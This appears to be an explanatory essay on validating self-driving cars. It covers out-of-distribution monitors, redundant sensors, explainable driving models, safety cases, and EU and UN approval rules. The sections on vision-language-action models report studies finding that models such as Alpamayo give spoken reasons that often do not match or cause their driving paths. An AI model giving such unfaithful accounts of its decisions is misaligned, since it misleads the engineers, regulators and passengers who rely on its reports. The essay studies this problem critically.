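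Some monitors are meant to detect unfamiliar images so that the car can slow down or stop before the network makes a mistake. One common design records the network's internal activity on its training images and raises an alarm when a new image produces activity far from anything recorded. Another runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

Such a monitor needs a threshold for how unfamiliar an image must be to trigger an alarm. If it checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one ordinary image in 10,000, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, which is too many if the car brakes each time. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more of the unfamiliar images. Developers can measure false alarms on normal drives, but they cannot measure misses the same way because they have no representative sample of things nobody has anticipated.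 They can leave kangaroos out of the training data and test whether the monitor flags them, but a monitor that flags every kangaroo might still miss an overturned trailer.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can also raise false alarms and miss dangers. A new advertisement on a bus may differ from the training images but require no response. The monitor might not flag Koopman's scene of a construction worker holding a stop sign, because every part of the scene is familiar. The monitor may also be a learned network, which developers then have to verify as well. Ladner and colleagues list one such network, which detects shifts away from the training data, among the competition's problems.

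### Testing redundant subsystems separately

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that RSS needs reliable perception. Their target is at most one dangerous perception error per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate they give for deaths with human drivers. Testing this directly would take at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, so they propose a way to test perception with far fewer miles.

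One proposal is to build three perception subsystems based on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar. Each classifies the situation as dangerous or safe, and the car follows the majority. The car then misses a real danger, or brakes for one that doesn't exist, only if at least two subsystems make the same mistake at the same time.

The arithmetic is the same as for three voting programs. If each subsystem independently makes each kind of error with probability p per hour, the probability that two subsystems make the same kind of error together is at most 6p², because there are three pairs and two kinds of error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include a factor c for errors that coincide more often than chance would predict, which gives 6cp². With c equal to 1, meeting the target requires a p of about 1.3 in 100,000. Engineers would then need on the order of 100,000 hours of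 data instead of a billion.

They could also record these hours once and replay them for each new software version, since how the car drives has little effect on what its sensors can detect. This would help greatly with frequent updates, as long as developers did not gradually tune the software to those recordings.

The result depends on c, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue should be small because the sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. They expect fog to cause different errors in cameras and lidar, with cameras missing real objects and lidar reporting false ones. These physical arguments are plausible, but the paper includes no measurements of how often the subsystems fail together.

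The method can tolerate some dependence between subsystems. Suppose two subsystems are independent in any given weather, but heavy rain, which falls 1% of the time, makes each 100 times as likely to miss something. Then c is about 26. The required testing grows with the square root of c, so it rises only about fivefold, to roughly 390,000 hours.

Shared blind spots are far more damaging. If a fixed share of one subsystem's errors always coincides with the same error in another, the probability of a joint error falls only in proportion to the subsystem's error probability p, rather than p². The table shows how this affects the amount of data required.

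| Share of errors that two subsystems have in common | Hours needed per subsystem | Miles at 30 miles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 77,000 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 million | 180 million |
| 1 in 100 | 60 million | 1.8 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 600 million | 18 billion |

If one error in ten is shared, most of the saving disappears. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs makes such overlap plausible. For example, engineers may label the data for all the subsystems with the same idea of what a pedestrian looks like. For some hazards, the sensors provide hardly any redundancy. Radar and lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so a majority vote among the three sensors makes little sense for that task.

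Measuring the overlap on ordinary drives would take longer than the test it is meant to replace. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one error in 1,000 is shared, engineers would need to record about 3,000 errors by one subsystem, none of them shared. At the error rate required in that row of the table, this would take 18 billion hours. Engineers can speed this up by driving in fog, heavy rain and low sun, where errors are more common, and checking whether the subsystems fail together. That can reveal shared weaknesses they already suspect, but a type of object that all three subsystems miss may not appear in those tests.

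## Explainable driving models and what explanation adds

A runtime guard can keep a car from running a red light even if nobody knows why the learned driving model would have driven through it. An explainable model is meant to give that reason in a form people can check. Engineers can build readable steps into a model from the start, or analyse an opaque one after training.

An explanation helps with safety only if it is faithful, meaning it gives the actual cause of the output. Suppose a car brakes behind a cyclist and its display highlights the cyclist as the reason, but the network reacted to a shadow on the road. An engineer who trusts the display will add tests with cyclists but not with shadows.

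### Maps of what influenced the output

A saliency map colours each part of a camera image according to its influence on the model's output. In the simplest version, a program calculates for each pixel how much the steering angle would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and gives the largest effects the strongest colours.

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes a related tool for a network that turns camera images into steering angles. The network gives each region of the image an attention weight and multiplies the region's data by that weight before it calculates the angle. A region with a weight near zero can contribute very little, but a high weight doesn't prove that a region mattered, because later calculations may cancel its contribution. Kim and Canny masked each highlighted patch in turn, recalculated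 the steering, and kept only the patches whose removal changed it. On 16 hours of recorded driving, this removed many spurious patches, and those that remained showed features that human drivers also use.

Many saliency maps come without such an experiment. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two ways to test them. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what the network has learned. The other trains a network on data with shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network learned should change drastically in both cases. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using the network.

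Those experiments used image classifiers, but the same error could easily happen with a self-driving car. A cyclist has a sharp outline against a grey road, so a map that mostly traces edges will highlight her whether or not she influenced the steering.

Even a faithful map shows only which parts of one image influenced the network. If it highlights a skateboarder, the engineer still doesn't know whether the network reacted to the body, the board or the speed. For the detector that discards people who move faster than walking pace, she needs to know whether it reacted to the speed.

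### Readable steps between the camera and the path

Some learned planners produce a cost map, which assigns a penalty to each place the car could be. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes one built at Uber. Its network takes lidar data and a map, and produces boxes around other road users, predictions of where they will go, and a penalty for every nearby position at each moment of the next few seconds. The planner then generates many physically drivable paths, adds up the penalties along each, and picks the path with the lowest total. If a path close to a cyclist has penalties of 2, 3 and 9 at three successive moments, and a path further left has penalties of 3, 4 and 4, the planner picks the left path because its total is 11 rather than 14.

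The costs explain more than the boxes do because they determine the path by construction. An engineer who finds a low cost where the cyclist is has found the fault. The boxes come from a separate output of the same network and aren't included in the sum, so the network could draw a perfect box around the cyclist and still assign a low cost to the space she occupies. But the cost map doesn't show why the network assigned a cost of 9 rather than 2.

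A planner can instead take only readable data as input. PlanT, one of the systems that Guan and colleagues review, plans from descriptions of objects rather than from images. An engineer can delete a parked van from the input and see how this affects the path. But a cyclist who is missing from the input cannot affect the path.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generalized this idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their networks first predict concepts that people have named, then calculate the answer from those concepts alone. DeepDriving, an earlier system that Guan and colleagues also describe, worked similarly. It predicted quantities directly relevant to driving, such as the car's angle to the road and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and a simple controller turned them into steering and speed.

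Suppose an explainable driving model estimates a 0.9 probability of a red light and a gap of 40 metres to the next car, then brakes. An engineer can set the red-light probability to zero without changing the gap. If the car now drives on, the red-light estimate caused the braking.

The list of concepts also limits what the car can respond to. In Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign, a model with the concepts "person" and "stop sign" but not "person controlling traffic" cannot represent that the worker is controlling traffic. Engineers can add that concept once they think of it, but they can't add concepts for hazards nobody has thought of.

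Concept values can also carry more information than their names suggest. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) describes this problem, called leakage. For example, a network might output 0.91 for a red light on a wet road and 0.93 on a dry one, and the controller could learn to use the difference. Someone reading the value would learn only that the light is red, though the number also encodes the road surface. Rounding the values to yes or no reduces the leakage but also discards the network's uncertainty.

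### Reasons in words

Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, introduced LINGO-1 in 2023. LINGO-1 commented on the driving but did not control the car, so its sentences could not have caused anything the car did, though Fortune (2023) reported that it could answer customers' questions and explain the reasoning behind its driving. Its successor, LINGO-2, both controls the car and comments on the driving. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, a vision model turns camera images into tokens, the small units of data that a language model processes. The language model combines these tokens with the car's speed and route to produce both a driving path and a commentary.

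NVIDIA, which supplies chips and software to carmakers, followed with the system described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). A language model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It writes a short reason, such as slowing for a pedestrian, then produces a coarse path as tokens. A second network turns this path into 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, that the car can physically follow. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds. Engineers call such systems vision-language-action models.

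NVIDIA says earlier collections of driving explanations often contained vague advice to be cautious, or irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some cited events that happened after the decision, because the labellers had watched the whole video. NVIDIA's own labels, which people and software produced together, link a specific decision to evidence visible beforehand. NVIDIA reports that, compared with a version that produced only paths, its model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases and left the road 35% less often in simulation.

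These results concern how well the models drive. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. A label explains why a recorded driver probably acted as they did, but a model that learns to write such explanations may plan its own path for other reasons.

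Alpamayo-R1 writes a reason before it plans the path, so the reason can influence the path. But the path also depends directly on the images. If a pedestrian in the image leads the model both to write "pedestrian" and to brake, the two outputs will agree even if the written reason has no effect on the braking.

### Changing the reason to see whether the path changes

Experimenters can separate these possibilities by changing the sentence while keeping the images the same. An earlier study by Song and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with and without reasoning. According to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), models trained without reasoning still planned well, and Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was a by-product. But comparing separately trained models cannot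 show whether a particular model uses what it writes.

Manalu and colleagues therefore edited the reasons generated by four finished models. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision in it, for example from nudging right to nudging left. Then they had the model plan its path from the same images. Because any rewording might shift the path slightly, they also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

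| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | <0.01 |
| Meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated with a template | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

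The figures are average shifts of the path in metres. Except in the last row, they exclude the effect of paraphrasing. ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of normal text mattered more than its content. This is unsurprising for ORION, whose planner receives an internal summary rather than the written words. Manalu and colleagues left another model, OmniDrive, out of the experiment because its planner does not use the generated reasoning.

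Alpamayo-1.5, a later version with additional training, did respond to the content. Changing the decision moved its path by about half a metre on average, which was 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But deleting the reason moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. So a false reason can disturb this model's path, but the model's own reason adds little to what it already gets from the images.

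A low figure in this experiment shows only that the sentence is a poor explanation of what the car did. It does not necessarily mean the car drove badly, because the edited reasons often contradict the images. A car is right to brake for a visible pedestrian even when the sentence says the road is clear.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited reasons with the paths. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes and 66 of 74 on another. The path matched the text in 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is about the rate expected by chance.

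The Alpamayo figures may make the model look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, and the Alpamayo examples they print are small nudges around obstacles. A car that drives 64 metres around a bend of 500-metre radius ends up about 4 metres to one side, so its endpoint would not reveal a half-metre nudge the other way. AutoVLA's announced left and right moves ended about 7 metres apart, so they were probably mostly turns.

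AutoVLA's text matched its path very well, but editing the decisions in that text had little effect on the path. A match between the two is therefore weak evidence that the text reflects how the model chose its path. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the sentence about turning and the turn itself.

In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The new reasons no longer mentioned that object. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right because of a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same. The paper does not report how often this happened.

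Related work suggests the same, though not conclusively. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, the accuracy of the answers was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the paths (−0.1), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, and its path did not change, but they tried this on only one scene.

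Foutter and colleagues had a person compare how an Alpamayo model handled 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs during training. The model's paths often improved even where its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's path, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its stated reason stayed the same.

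Developers can try to train for faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, Pinocchio, to detect contradictions between the scene, its description, the justification, the decision and the path, and used its scores as a reward in training the planner. They report that the resulting planner was 4% more faithful than one trained by the leading existing method and responded 1.6 times as strongly to edited images of rare situations. However, they prove only that a faithful model must be free of such contradictions. A model could pass every consistency check and still calculate its path without using the text.

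### Letting stated facts veto a path

Jain and colleagues, from two German universities and Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, looked for a place where a model's statements would have a traceable effect. They froze the weights of Drive-JEPA, an existing end-to-end planner. For each scene, the planner proposes 32 paths for the next four seconds, scores them, and picks the one with the highest score.

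A separate language model, fine-tuned on about 21,000 scenes, writes a fact sheet about the current scene. The sheet lists the traffic light and the distance to its stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the free width on both sides, nearby road users and their speeds, and the distance to the first place where the car has to stop. A program then removes every path that breaks any of five rules. For example, a path must stay at least half a metre from other road users and must not cross the stop line at a red light. The planner uses the remaining path it ranks highest. If none remain, it keeps its original choice.

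For comparison, Jain and colleagues also gave the facts to two learned components, a network that re-ranks the 32 paths and a retrained version of the planner's final layers. They tested everything on difficult scenes from the NAVSIM test, using a score out of 100 that covers safety, progress and comfort.

An improved score alone would not show that using the facts caused the improvement. The planner's first choice in difficult scenes is often bad, so almost any change might help. Jain and colleagues therefore added a matched control, which switched to the planner's next-best path in the same scenes without consulting any facts.

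| Use of the facts | Score without facts | Score with facts | Advantage over matched control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, with the language model's facts | 41.2 | 43.6 | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Rules, with exact facts | 41.2 | 45.6 | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |
| Re-ranking network | 36.7 | 35.5 | Not reported |
| Retrained final layers | 40.8 | 39.4 | Not reported |

With the language model's facts, most of the advantage over the control could be real or due to chance. With exact facts from maps and human annotations, the advantage is clear. A real car would not have exact facts, so this second result only shows what better perception might achieve.

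The learned components did not detectably benefit from the facts. The re-ranking network used them, since removing them changed its choice in more than a third of the scenes. But nobody could say which fact had changed a given choice, and only about half of the chosen paths were compatible with the fact sheet. Jain and colleagues call these components weak baselines, so a better design might make better use of the same information.

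In contrast, every intervention by the rules comes with a faithful explanation. If the explanation for removing a path is a red light on the fact sheet, that entry did cause the removal, though the entry itself may be false. The rules changed the path in 1,221 scenes, and the simulator confirmed the stated problem in only 40% of them.

In real images, the language model missed about a third of the red lights, and it called the road clear in one out of five scenes where the car had to stop. A missed red light triggers no rule, so there is no explanation where an engineer would need one. Further training on the most frequent errors made the model's facts more accurate, but the gain in the score shrank from 2.4 points to 1.2.

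Jain and colleagues then built a stronger system that uses no stated facts. A learned scorer that chose better paths and another network that kept successive plans consistent together raised the score from 41.2 to 51.8. A limit on travel distance, taken from the fact sheet, added only 0.3 points on the difficult scenes and lowered the score by 2.0 on ordinary ones. Where the original planner had failed, distances from the wrong scene helped about as much as the right ones, so the benefit there probably came simply from stopping earlier.

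The facts were also least reliable in unusual situations. The stated free distance was within two metres of the truth in about nine out of ten groups of common scenes, but in only about half of the groups of rare scenes. Koopman's long tail of rare hazards consists of such rare scenes, and an explanation would save the most test driving there.

### How an explanation could replace miles

Engineers who know the mechanism behind a car's behavior can treat many situations as one, whereas test driving shows only how the car behaved in the situations it met.

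Suppose a car brakes fully as soon as the gap to a stationary obstacle falls below a limit, and the limit depends only on the car's speed and how slippery the road is. An engineer drives it towards an obstacle at ten speeds on three surfaces. If it stops in time in all 30 tests, it will also stop in time when it starts from farther away. She can check the limits for speeds in between by calculation. She doesn't need to repeat the tests at dusk, with a red truck or beside an advertisement, because none of these affects when the car brakes.

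Suppose a network makes the same decision and may react to any pixel. Even if only 20 details of the scene can each be present or absent, there are about a million combinations for each of the 30 tests, or about 31 million tests in all. In practice, the details are harder to list.

Knowing what the braking does not depend on therefore reduces the testing needed. Most explanations claim much less. A sentence such as "braking because the gap is short" names one cause but does not rule out that a shadow would have prevented the braking. A saliency map shows that the shadow had little influence in one image, but not that it never will. A rule or a concept bottleneck excludes other influences by design, as long as the concept values do not carry hidden information.

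However, if a learned detector estimates the gap from camera images, testing that detector still involves the 31 million combinations. The 30 tests then show only that the car stops in time if the detector reports the right gap. Like a runtime guard, the rule does not help with an obstacle that the detector misses.

Separating the two stages still helps, because engineers can test the rule with a few drives and the detector on recordings. But they can't learn about the detector's rare failures by reading the rule.

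Explanations are more dependable for finding faults than for ruling them out. An engineer loses some time on a wrong explanation of why a car failed to detect a skateboarder, but a correct one can reveal a whole class of failures. To claim that no such classes remain, engineers would need explanations of cases nobody has examined.

An explanation can raise the prior confidence θ that the car meets its engineering target, and Zhao and colleagues' method can convert that increase into miles saved. With a target of a tenth of the human death rate, each doubling of the odds that the car meets it reduces the death-free driving required by about 71 million miles. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies those odds by nine and saves 224 million of the 300 million miles.

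The more often unsafe cars would produce equally good explanations, the less an explanation should raise θ. Suppose engineers check whether a car's stated reasons match its paths. If 90% of the cars that meet the target would pass, but only 45% of the others, then passing doubles the odds that a car meets the target. If 90% of the others would pass too, passing leaves the odds unchanged and can't replace any test miles.

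Once developers train a model to make its reasons match its actions, a high consistency score is weaker evidence that the car is safe. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make Alpamayo-R1's reasons and actions more consistent, and reports a 37% improvement. This may improve the model, but engineers would need a test that the training did not target, such as editing the reason or removing the object it cites and checking whether the action changes.

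The experiments described here do not provide the two pass rates. Manalu, Chembu, Foutter and Jain, with their colleagues, measured changes in paths, correct answers, consistency and driving scores, but none of them estimated how many test miles an explanation would save. Researchers could estimate this in a simulator by planting known faults in some driving models in a set, then giving one group of engineers the explanations and another only the driving records. They would compare how many simulated miles each group needed to identify the unsafe models. Until such figures exist, a developer who raises θ because a model is explainable is relying on judgement.

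### Readable by design, or judged by results

Rudin (2019) made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and criminal record, simple models often perform as well as opaque ones.

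A planner that receives gaps and speeds fits this description. Jain and colleagues' comparison of published results gives some support to Rudin's view. PDM-Closed, a planner that chooses among paths generated by rules, scored 56.6 on the difficult scenes, while the best camera-based planner scored 56.3. But PDM-Closed received the exact positions of everything around it, and the benchmark's scoring method is closely related to PDM-Closed's own. Pixels are not meaningful quantities in Rudin's sense. She points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples, but recognising a bird in a photograph is very different from detecting every pedestrian.

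Many developers, including Waymo, keep some readable structure inside a learned system. But Waymo also prefers a few large models, because they learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". The braking rule was so easy to test because it excluded other influences, and large models lose that advantage. But they can use details that no engineer thought to name, which may be worth it if those details prevent crashes.

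In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, also says that developers cannot just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear. He wants an architecture that is still end-to-end but supports a safety case.

Others think measured performance is enough. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2018 interview with Wired that people cannot explain how they do most things, and that demanding an explanation forces them to make up a story. He thought regulators should judge AI systems by their results, and that a self-driving car with far fewer accidents than human drivers is a good thing even if nobody quite knows how it works.

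Waymo's crash record is good evidence for this view, because the comparison with human drivers would be just as convincing if nobody could read any of the system's intermediate outputs. But a regulator has no such record when a developer applies for a new system's first permit, and only a partly relevant one after an update. Human learners don't have a record either, but examiners know from long experience how people who pass a driving test go on to drive. Nobody has that experience with a new kind of network, so its developer has to justify θ in some other way, and a faithful explanation is one of several options.

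Companies also have a commercial reason to offer explanations. Fortune presented LINGO-1 as an answer to customers' demand for trust after delays and problems elsewhere in the industry. Wayve has since acknowledged that the accuracy of LINGO-2's explanations needs more work, according to MSPoweruser's *Wayve's new autonomous AI LINGO-2 can interact with passengers and take orders*. NVIDIA is less cautious in its marketing page *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026), which claims that Alpamayo 1.5's explanations improve safety auditing and build trust. This is the model whose announced direction matched its path in 71 of 155 cases. Even if that measure was unfair to small nudges, a passenger who hears a fluent reason cannot tell whether it had anything to do with the steering.

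## Safety cases and approval rules that combine the evidence

A developer who wants to launch a new driverless car may have crash records from earlier versions, simulated drives, track tests, a few proofs and perhaps some explanations. None of these is enough alone, and most depend on assumptions that the developer has to check with another kind of evidence. A safety case combines this evidence in an argument. It starts with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe as a driverless taxi in Phoenix", and breaks it down into smaller claims that can be checked against evidence. The developer then explains why the evidence supports the smaller claims, and why these are enough to establish the main one.

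### One branch, for a child between parked cars

Suppose one branch of a safety case concerns a child who steps out from between parked cars, as in the Santa Monica crash. The developer claims that the car will hit a child no more than once in 100 million miles, counting only children who appear at least eight metres ahead. The numbers are invented, but the structure is typical.

| Smaller claim | Main evidence | How it could be wrong |
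|---|---|---|
| Children step out like this about once in 100,000 miles | Recorded traffic | The recordings miss school hours |
| The car drives at 16 miles per hour or less where parked cars could hide a child | Simulation, and a proof about a speed rule | The car fails to notice the parked cars |
| At that speed, it can stop within eight metres | Stopping-distance formula and brake tests on a track | The road is wet |
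| It starts braking within half a second for at least 999 children in 1,000 | Recorded and staged cases | The dummies are easier to detect than real children |

The speed limit is based on the car's stopping distance. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within eight metres from about 16 miles per hour. From 25 miles per hour, it would still be travelling at about 22 miles per hour when it reached the child. The safety case needs a separate claim for children who appear closer than eight metres, and somebody has to decide how much risk to them is acceptable.

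The last claim is the hardest to support because it concerns a learned detector. If the car meets such a child once in 100,000 miles and fails to react to one in 1,000 of them, it hits one child per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this would take about 300 million miles of driving without such a collision. The car would meet about 3,000 such children over that distance, and only those encounters would test the claim, so the developer can replay or stage 3,000 cases instead.

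A safety case can make up for missing miles in this way only if the 3,000 cases resemble the ones the car will meet. Running the same dummy across the same sunny track 3,000 times would not be enough. A faithful explanation could help by showing that the detector doesn't depend on, say, the colour of the child's coat. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians supports the branch as a whole, but it covers all kinds of pedestrians and many versions of the software.

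### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, is the standard that deals most directly with safety cases for self-driving cars. Koopman was its principal author. It lists topics that the safety case has to address, such as machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of people outside the car, and a developer who leaves one out generally has to justify the omission. It doesn't prescribe particular road tests or set a maximum failure rate.

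ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, but no one can count the hazardous scenarios that remain unknown. The standard leaves it to the developer to set an acceptance criterion and derive a validation target from it. In the example, the criterion is one collision per 100 million miles and the target for the detector is 3,000 cases.

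ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, focuses on AI components. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of ISO standard. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component, justify their data, analyse possible errors and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the child detector, they would have to justify the claim that the data contain enough examples of small, partly hidden people in poor light. Explanations of a model can serve as evidence under all three documents, but none requires the model to be explainable.

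Waymo published its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The paper groups hazards by whether they come from the system's architecture (such as a failed computer), its driving behaviour, or the running of the service (such as a remote assistant's mistake). Waymo's method is to revise the safety case as the software and service change, and to assess how credible the argument and evidence are. The paper doesn't include the completed case, so outsiders cannot see what Waymo claimed about school buses before its August 2025 update, or why its checks missed the fault.

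### An argument written to persuade

The company that writes a safety case usually wants a regulator or its own managers to accept it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long warned that people arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave found in his official review (2009) that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

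One reply is to have independent reviewers look for reasons each claim might be false. UL 4600 requires independent assessment. Reviewers help only if they have enough time, access and freedom to reject the case. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, whose work Haddon-Cave also criticised.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims remain true after launch. Suppose the safety case in the example also claims that the car starts braking within 0.4 seconds for at least 99 in 100 children. A fleet the size of Waymo's drives about 17 million miles a month and would meet about 170 such children in that time, so if the claim is true, it should brake late for only one or two of them. Eight late reactions in a month would be strong evidence that the claim is false, and engineers could act on it even if no car had hit anyone.

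The European Commission presented research on such indicators to a UN working group in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that catalogues vehicle regulation documents, summarises the results. The researchers used SHRP2, a large collection of recorded human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They measured how well simple indicators distinguished crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

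Measures such as time to collision are useful warnings, but a car that fails to detect a child records no time to collision with her. Developers therefore need another sensor, or people reviewing recordings, to find the children the car did not detect.

### How the European Union approves a system it cannot fully inspect

In the European Union, an approval authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets the rules for the driving system of a fully automated vehicle. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how this regulation deals with software that nobody can fully inspect.

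Eriksson starts from three forms of opacity that Jenna Burrell described in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). A company may keep an algorithm secret, people may lack the training to read it, or even experts with full access may be unable to follow it because it doesn't match human reasoning. He adds a fourth form, in which behaviour is opaque because it emerges from a system's interaction with an open, physical environment. This can affect even a car whose code is perfectly readable. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, depended on how a courtesy feature, new predictions and a waiting bus interacted.

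The regulation addresses secrecy by requiring the manufacturer to disclose a good deal to the authority, including an outline of the software architecture, how it determined the system's logic, and the uncertainty of its test results. Specialist technical services can assess this information, which helps with the lack of expertise. But an architecture diagram doesn't explain why a network fails to detect someone. For that problem, and for behaviour that emerges on the road, Eriksson identifies three shifts in how regulators work.

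Regulators limit where the car can drive. The rules originally covered vehicles on predefined areas or routes and automated parking in predefined facilities. The manufacturer sets the limits of the operational design domain, and the system must recognise when the car is about to leave it. The conditions it must recognise include rain, fog, light and road markings. These limits help in a snowstorm, but not when the car meets an unfamiliar object on a clear day inside the permitted area.

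They also judge how the whole system behaves in scenarios, rather than how particular components work. The regulation's text largely supports this reading, although manufacturers also have to describe the main components and how the system handles failures. The requirement that the car anticipate danger from pedestrians hidden from view closely fits the child example, but it doesn't specify a speed. The regulation also requires the car to handle all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios, which leaves open how to test for one that nobody foresaw.

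Finally, regulators rely on road tests and monitoring after launch, which Eriksson argues removes the boundary between testing and deployment. He concludes that the public have become subjects in a continuously extended laboratory, and that type approval never resolves the uncertainty. The boundary still exists formally, because the manufacturer must declare the system free of unreasonable risk before approval, but the statistics support Eriksson's conclusion. A footnote to the regulation suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles per hour, a new type of car would have to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show that it meets this target, and it will not have driven that far before approval.

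The EU has limited this experiment by capping registrations at 1,500 a year for each type. If 1,500 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 75 million miles. A type ten times as deadly as American drivers would then cause about eight deaths in its first year, far fewer than a fleet of a million such cars would cause. The cap also slows the collection of good evidence, since that fleet would need ten years to drive 750 million miles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift the cap with automated valet parking, where cars move very slowly, and adds safety requirements for it. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, the European Commission also plans to allow unlimited production of other automated vehicles and to set up test corridors.

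Under one technical rule, the car must record which software version was running during every emergency manoeuvre, collision or system failure. If a regulator also knew the miles driven with each version, it could see whether problems became more common after an update.

### UN, British and American rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, while Global Technical Regulation 26 also accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the main requirements are that manufacturers have an audited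 safety management system, credible simulation tools, and monitoring and reporting after launch, and that the car drives at least as well as a competent human.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This lets the same rules cover very different designs, but gives assessors a lot of discretion. In September 2026, British officials noted that Regulation 185 had no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

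Officials are still deciding how to treat AI. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how manufacturers manage data, models and changes, which would avoid AI tests for each product and fresh approval of each model update. This is attractive because updates are frequent, but a well-run process can still produce a faulty update, as happened with the school-bus fault. An audit can give an assessor some reason to believe that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, but it is unlikely to justify the 99% confidence at which Zhao and colleagues' method eliminates most of the test miles.

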